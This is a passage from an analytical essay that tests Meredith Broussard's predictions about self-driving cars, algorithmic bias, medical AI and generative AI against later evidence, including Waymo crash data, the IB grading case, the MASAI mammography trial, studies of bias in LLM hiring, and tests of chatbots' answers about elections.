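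The IIHS result matters most because Waymo didn't produce it, though it relies on mileage that Waymo reported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes count as reportable.

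Empty cars make the injury figures look better, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in injury rates between driverless crashes and crashes involving human drivers. They can't explain the airbag figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

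Blame is harder to measure than crash rates. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the rest also seemed to be other people's fault. But the review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, and Jang has evidence that operators' accounts can affect which vehicle appears responsible. In 26 crashes, the damage suggested that the automated car had done the hitting, but a language model classifying the same crashes from operators' accounts produced that result in only seven.

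### How many deaths should there have been?

None of these figures isolates deaths. In Senate testimony, the NTSB counted 36,560 people killed on American roads in 2018, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. The death rate is therefore

$$\frac{36{,}560}{3.2 \times 10^{12}} \times 10^{8} \approx 1.14 \text{ deaths per 100 million miles.}$$

At 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to produce $1.14 \times 2.713 \approx 3.1$ deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If deaths occur independently at that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 4.5 percent chance ($e^{-3.1}$) of no deaths. Waymo's count isn't zero, because in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, was thrown in front of another car and died. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about an 18 percent chance of one death or none, so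 even a count of one couldn't show that Waymo prevents deaths.

The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. A fair count of fatal crashes involving human-driven vehicles would be higher. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately. Its figures for serious injuries are much more informative, because they work out to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate.

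### What the record leaves out

These results apply to one company within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads and weather its system is designed for. Other American operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Tesla also withholds the descriptions of its crashes. Leaving the domain can be dangerous. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

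A Waymo can signal a remote worker for help with a confusing scene, so its crash rates reflect the performance of both the software and its human helpers. Broussard quoted the technologist Jaron Lanier's prediction that someone would always be working behind the scenes. He was right, though the car still does the driving.

A fair judgement of her 2018 warning also has to include the companies that failed, because someone who trusted the industry then would have trusted them too. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the programs of Uber and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Broussard was also right to be suspicious of "coming soon" promises. Waymo said in November 2017 that it would invite the public to ride within months, but its public service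 in Phoenix began in 2020.

Her broad claim that the self-driving car doesn't really work has nevertheless failed. In January, Zipper (2026) could still argue in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. After the IIHS study in July, that position is hard to defend for Waymo's crash rate in the cities it serves, though it remains reasonable for deaths and for other companies. Waymo's record doesn't cover school buses, but it counts against Broussard's prediction if she meant that computers must drive worse than people.

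### Pedestrians with darker skin

Critics sometimes add that self-driving cars are worse at detecting people with dark skin. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced a 2026 version of this claim, by the Atlantic writer Xochitl Gonzalez, to its likely origins. One was a 2023 draft paper that tested pedestrian-detection software on photographs and found that it missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. That difference disappeared in the published version, where the software missed 29.7 percent of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.2 percent of light-skinned ones, though children were still harder to detect than adults. A 2019 study did find a disparity by skin color, but in software that is now out of date.

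According to the rebuttal, the researchers also hadn't tested Waymo's system, which uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. The additional sensors make a large disparity unlikely, but that is inferred from the system's design rather than measured. Waymo's 93 percent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is for all pedestrians combined, so it can't show whether different groups benefit equally.

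Broussard doesn't make this claim in the 2018 article or in the excerpt from her chapter. The article mentions that similar image-recognition software had labeled photos of Black people as gorillas, but she uses this to argue that a car might misread a stop sign. The Argument doesn't mention her, and its rebuttal shouldn't count against what she wrote in 2018.

### Trains, buses and phone blockers

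Broussard's argument about congestion doesn't depend on how safe self-driving cars are, and it is as good as it was in 2018. She wrote that nobody needs a self-driving car to avoid traffic, and that spending more on public transport would be a more straightforward remedy. She had waited for three trains to pass at rush hour in San Francisco before she could squeeze into one. A robotaxi takes up as much road as any other car, and it adds to traffic when it drives empty between passengers. Waymo cites studies which conclude that shared autonomous cars could greatly reduce total driving, but those studies describe what might happen. It also argues that cities needn't choose between robotaxis and public transport, since private investors pay for its cars, and it has begun to reward riders in the San Francisco Bay Area who combine the two.

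She was less convincing when she applied the same reasoning to safety. She compares building self-driving cars to improve safety with sending nano-bots to kill bugs on houseplants, and proposes that carmakers install a device to block drivers' phones. That might well save lives sooner and more cheaply, and Zipper also thinks there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. But a phone blocker does nothing about drunk drivers, and it wouldn't have helped Steve Mahan get to his doctor.

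## What did "More Than a Glitch" and her later comments change?

Broussard's case against self-driving cars rested mostly on how badly they drove, so it weakened as they improved. Such progress does less to weaken the argument of *More Than a Glitch*, published in March 2023, because the book is mainly about whom a system harms, and a system can harm people even when it works as its makers intended.

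In the book, a glitch is a temporary blip that programmers can ignore, unlike a bug, which lasts and deserves their attention. Broussard argues that people treat racism, sexism and ableism (discrimination against disabled people) in software as glitches, although these problems come from the data, the design and the society that produced both. Her clearest example is how databases store gender. In *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, an April 2023 interview in Undark, she recalls learning in college to store it as one of two fixed values. This saved memory when memory was expensive, and it matched the common view of gender. Schools, banks and insurers still run systems from that era, and new software has to exchange data with them. As a result, a transgender customer can have problems with a bank even if nobody working there today is prejudiced.

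### From whether it works to whom it harms

In her thesis, Broussard writes that "Artificial Unintelligence" explored institutional failures of technology, while "More Than a Glitch" explored the structural problems in society that algorithms make worse. She attributes the change partly to her audiences, who asked most about her chapter on the people who launched AI, and partly to the pandemic. While volunteering for the Covid Tracking Project, which gathered data from state websites, she saw that historically marginalized groups were dying at much higher rates.

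Broussard's later work changed the emphasis of her critique. The 2018 book had already warned that software trained on existing prices would overcharge women, poor people and minorities, and had called for audits and regulation. In 2023 she made those remedies central and added that some systems perhaps shouldn't be used at all. She kept the idea of technochauvinism, which she now also found in police departments that treated crime statistics as objective, and still described AI as "just math" that people confuse with Hollywood's version.

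Her remedies aren't always consistent. Her thesis is that the solution is to root out algorithms that treat some groups as "other", rather than to make technology more inclusive. Yet she also recommends letting people edit their own gender in a database, which makes the database more inclusive. Both can be right in different cases, since a police force can give up live facial recognition but a school needs student records.

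An algorithmic audit is supposed to help with such decisions. An auditor inside a company can examine the model, code and training data, while an outsider compares the system's inputs and outputs to infer how it works. Broussard wants developers to include bias tests among those they already run.

They would also have to choose a measure of bias, and the choice can decide the result. Broussard credits ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with pioneering this kind of journalism. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, ProPublica found, COMPAS had labeled 45 percent of Black people and 23 percent of white people as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both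 statements can be true. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders the program misses. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If PPV is 60 percent and FNR is 40 percent in both groups, the program will wrongly flag 40 percent of the people who would not reoffend in a group where half do, but only 17 percent in a group where 30 percent do. An audit can measure these differences, but people have to decide which are unfair. The reoffending rate, $p$, is also suspect because it comes from arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol.

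Broussard judges the risk of facial recognition by how it is used. In McCarty Carino's *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says* (2023), she calls unlocking a phone low-risk and scanning live police video high-risk, because misidentification exposes people with darker skin to surveillance and false arrest. *More Than a Glitch* draws on *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial programs identified gender in photographs of politicians. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

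The book also discusses Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested for a crime he hadn't committed after a face-matching program misidentified him. Face matching is a different task from guessing gender. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested matching programs in 2019, many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some of the most accurate identification programs showed no detectable difference, so the disparity is not built into the technology. Broussard's objection to police surveillance doesn't depend on this disparity, though, since a program that recognized everyone equally well would make surveillance more effective.

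### Imaginary grades for real students

The International Baccalaureate (IB) awards a secondary-school diploma that many universities accept. The pandemic prevented its May 2020 exams, so it had to grade students another way. The International Baccalaureate (2020) told schools that examiners would mark nearly all coursework, instead of the usual sample, and teachers would submit a predicted grade for each student in each subject. It would also use data from past exams and individual schools. According to the education magazine Tes (2020), this "school context" included how accurate a school's predictions had been and how its students' coursework compared with their exam results.

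Suppose, to simplify, that a school's students usually score one grade below their teachers' predictions. Lowering every prediction by one grade will get the school's average about right, but it will also mark down a student whose teachers judged her correctly. She can do nothing about it, because the adjustment is based on other people's exam results.

Isabel Castañeda was one of the top students at her public school in Colorado. She failed several courses, including high-level Spanish, her native language, according to The Star's *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias* (2020). Broussard (2020) discussed her case in a New York Times article, *When Algorithms Give Real Students Imaginary Grades*, and urged readers to resist calls for systems that promise to evaluate individual learning. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that other students had lost university offers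 and scholarships, and that nearly 25,000 people had signed a petition.

In *Awarding May 2020 results further information*, the International Baccalaureate defended itself by saying it had used an "awarding model, not a computer-based algorithm". The AI Incident Database, which catalogs harms linked to AI, classifies the model as a statistical algorithm, but one that falls outside its definition of AI. An algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs, so a formula that adjusts grades qualifies. The case supports Broussard's argument about automated decisions but reveals little about machine learning.

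In her thesis, she also states as fact that the system was biased and deprived lower-income students of college places and credits. The Star was more careful, calling the bias "suspected" in its headline. A model that penalizes schools with weak records could well hurt poorer students most, but one striking case can't establish that. Researchers would need to compare grades by family income.

About 700 of the 3,020 schools asked for a review. On August 17, the IB said it would base revised grades on predictions and coursework, and that no student's total would fall, according to Times Higher Education's *International Baccalaureate announces change to awarded results* (2020). This supports Broussard's view of the cause, because the IB had to change how it decided grades, not just repair a line of code. It also shows that an organization can correct such a fault quickly once it admits it.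 The new grades came just over five weeks after the old ones, though some students had already lost their places.

### Her own mammograms

Broussard's experiment with cancer detection began with a note in her medical chart that an AI had read her scan. She wondered what the AI had found, who had written it and what biases it had, but she was about to start treatment for breast cancer. After she recovered, she ran her own mammograms through an open-source detection program to see whether it would find the cancer that had been obvious to her doctor.

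The AI program that checked Broussard's scan for breast cancer drew a circle around an "area of concern" on a single flat image and returned a score between zero and one. In Vo's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, a June 2023 interview for The Markup, Broussard said she had expected "at least a humanlike diagnosis" based on her entire medical record. The score wasn't a percentage chance of cancer either. If it were, about 30 percent of scans with a score of 0.3 would turn out to be cancerous.

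The experiment demonstrates well what such software produces, and Broussard is candid that the surprise came from her own expectations. It is a very limited test of accuracy. She had one patient and already knew the answer, so she couldn't learn how often the program misses a tumor or raises a false alarm.

A Swedish trial called MASAI measured both. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas. The latest results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

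| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that surfaced after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 percent fall in missed cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. But the trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more, and it did. The share of cancers caught rose by a statistically significant amount, and the radiologists had fewer scans to read.

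Broussard told Vo that AI wouldn't replace radiologists "anytime soon", and in MASAI at least one radiologist still read every scan. She also said that cancer-detection AI had existed since the 1990s without getting good enough to replace doctors. Whether AI can replace doctors is a poor standard for judging its usefulness, because in MASAI it took over part of the second reader's work and screening improved. The results held across ages and levels of breast density, but they don't address another concern in her book, that medical algorithms learn from data with too little diversity.

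### What she said about generative AI

Broussard's first comments on ChatGPT applied the book's argument. She told Undark in April 2023 that biased data would produce biased output and that there was "no way of getting away from it". She mentioned an image generator that had drawn mostly men when asked for a CEO. A reader commented that the generator was mirroring reality, since most CEOs are men. That is a fair reply if the aim is to estimate who runs companies, but not if the pictures suggest who should. The same month, she told McCarty Carino that LLMs reproduce patterns from the internet, "some wonderful, some toxic, and none of it is guaranteed to be true".

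In June she told Vo that LLMs were "frozen in time". The free version of ChatGPT was trained on data ending in September 2021, and she worried that it would preserve outdated attitudes to race, gender and disability. She was right about the model, but an editor's note in the same interview reported that ChatGPT was gaining access to a search engine. Search has since become a standard feature of chatbots. Broussard also called LLMs an impressive scientific achievement and fun for the first 20 minutes. She was willing to believe that they were useful for something, but said she didn't yet know what.

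Broussard's position hardly changed over 2024 and 2025, although the technology changed a great deal. In the notes to a 2024 podcast, Keen wrote that in Broussard's view both nothing and everything had changed, since AI was disrupting the world while continuing to "spread stupidity and compound inequality". In her 2025 thesis, she argued that generative AI hadn't replaced journalists because it produces untruths and writes nearly identical stories from similar data. She also predicted that the social problems embedded in AI would "only become more entrenched". The latest article on her NYU faculty page, from April 2025, is titled "AI systems train on imperfect data and perpetuate biases".

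### Is the bias what she expected?

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether LLMs discriminate between job applicants. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models favored women over men with similar qualifications but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

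Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the task more realistic in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percent, always favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. Altering the models' internal signals for race and gender cut the gap to below 2.5 percent.

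These results support Broussard's warning that bias is common and hard to remove just by asking. But they count against her explanation that AI has the problems of the past built in, because some of the bias is the reverse of past prejudice. They also strengthen her case for audits, since an employer who assumed the software would repeat familiar prejudices would have looked for the wrong thing. Her own thesis contains a small sign of improvement. Software usually took her for a man, and she wrote "It is progress" when NotebookLM called her "they".

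### Wrong answers about elections

In spring 2024, Broussard's 22 data journalism students worked with Proof News, an investigative startup, to test five leading chatbots on the coming presidential election. The answers were inaccurate more than half the time. Reaching that one conclusion took 26 people a combined 320 hours, not counting time spent building the software, and Broussard called the effort "innovative and expensive".

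The class followed a larger test that January. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions. No model correctly answered that Texas bans campaign hats at polling places. Proof News used the models through developer APIs, and Meta objected that voters would see different answers in its own chatbot.

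Later tests found far fewer outright errors. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found none in its second round, although ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models with web search in ten states, chosen partly because their rules had been changing. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported a much worse result from the company Forum AI, but that figure combines errors with bias and poor sourcing.

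| Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, January 2024 | Five models | 51% of answers inaccurate |
| Broussard's class, spring 2024 | Five chatbots | More than half inaccurate |
| States United, September–October 2025 | Google AI and ChatGPT | 6.9% and 8.2% contained factual errors |
| States United, January–February 2026 | Google AI and ChatGPT | No factual errors |
| Forum AI, reported by The Star, May 2026 | Four chatbots | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
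| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, in English | Six models | 6% inaccurate, 6% outdated, 16% incomplete |

The tests used different questions and standards, so we can't calculate an exact rate of improvement from them. Broussard's finding was sound for 2024 but no longer describes the leading chatbots. The remaining errors matter, since one model gave the wrong date for Election Day. Every model also did worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71 percent of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of Spanish ones. *More Than a Glitch* is about this kind of harm, because an average score for English speakers would conceal it.

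Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calculates a "hallucination rate" from the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On a test of short factual questions reported in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. By Artificial Analysis's definition, their hallucination rates would be about 99 percent and 33 percent.

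The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on six of the other ten has a rate of 60 percent, but only six false answers. A model that gets 20 right and guesses wrong on eight of the other 80 has a rate of 10 percent, but eight false answers. Broussard's statement that nothing an LLM produces is guaranteed to be true remains correct, unless something else checks the output, as Lean does with proofs. But the large difference between OpenAI's two models suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

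### Useful for something

When Broussard said in June 2023 that she didn't know what LLMs were good for, some evidence of their usefulness already existed. That April, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had reported in *Generative AI at Work* that an AI assistant helped 5,179 customer support workers resolve 14 percent more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most.

The best-known evidence since then comes from programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments that gave an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those who used the assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools are useless at work. But the researchers counted tasks by the code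 changes developers proposed, and more changes aren't necessarily more valuable.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The study was small and its tools are now out of date, so it is a poor guide to how much current agents help programmers. But it still shows that people can be wrong when they feel a tool makes them faster, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the tool is useful.
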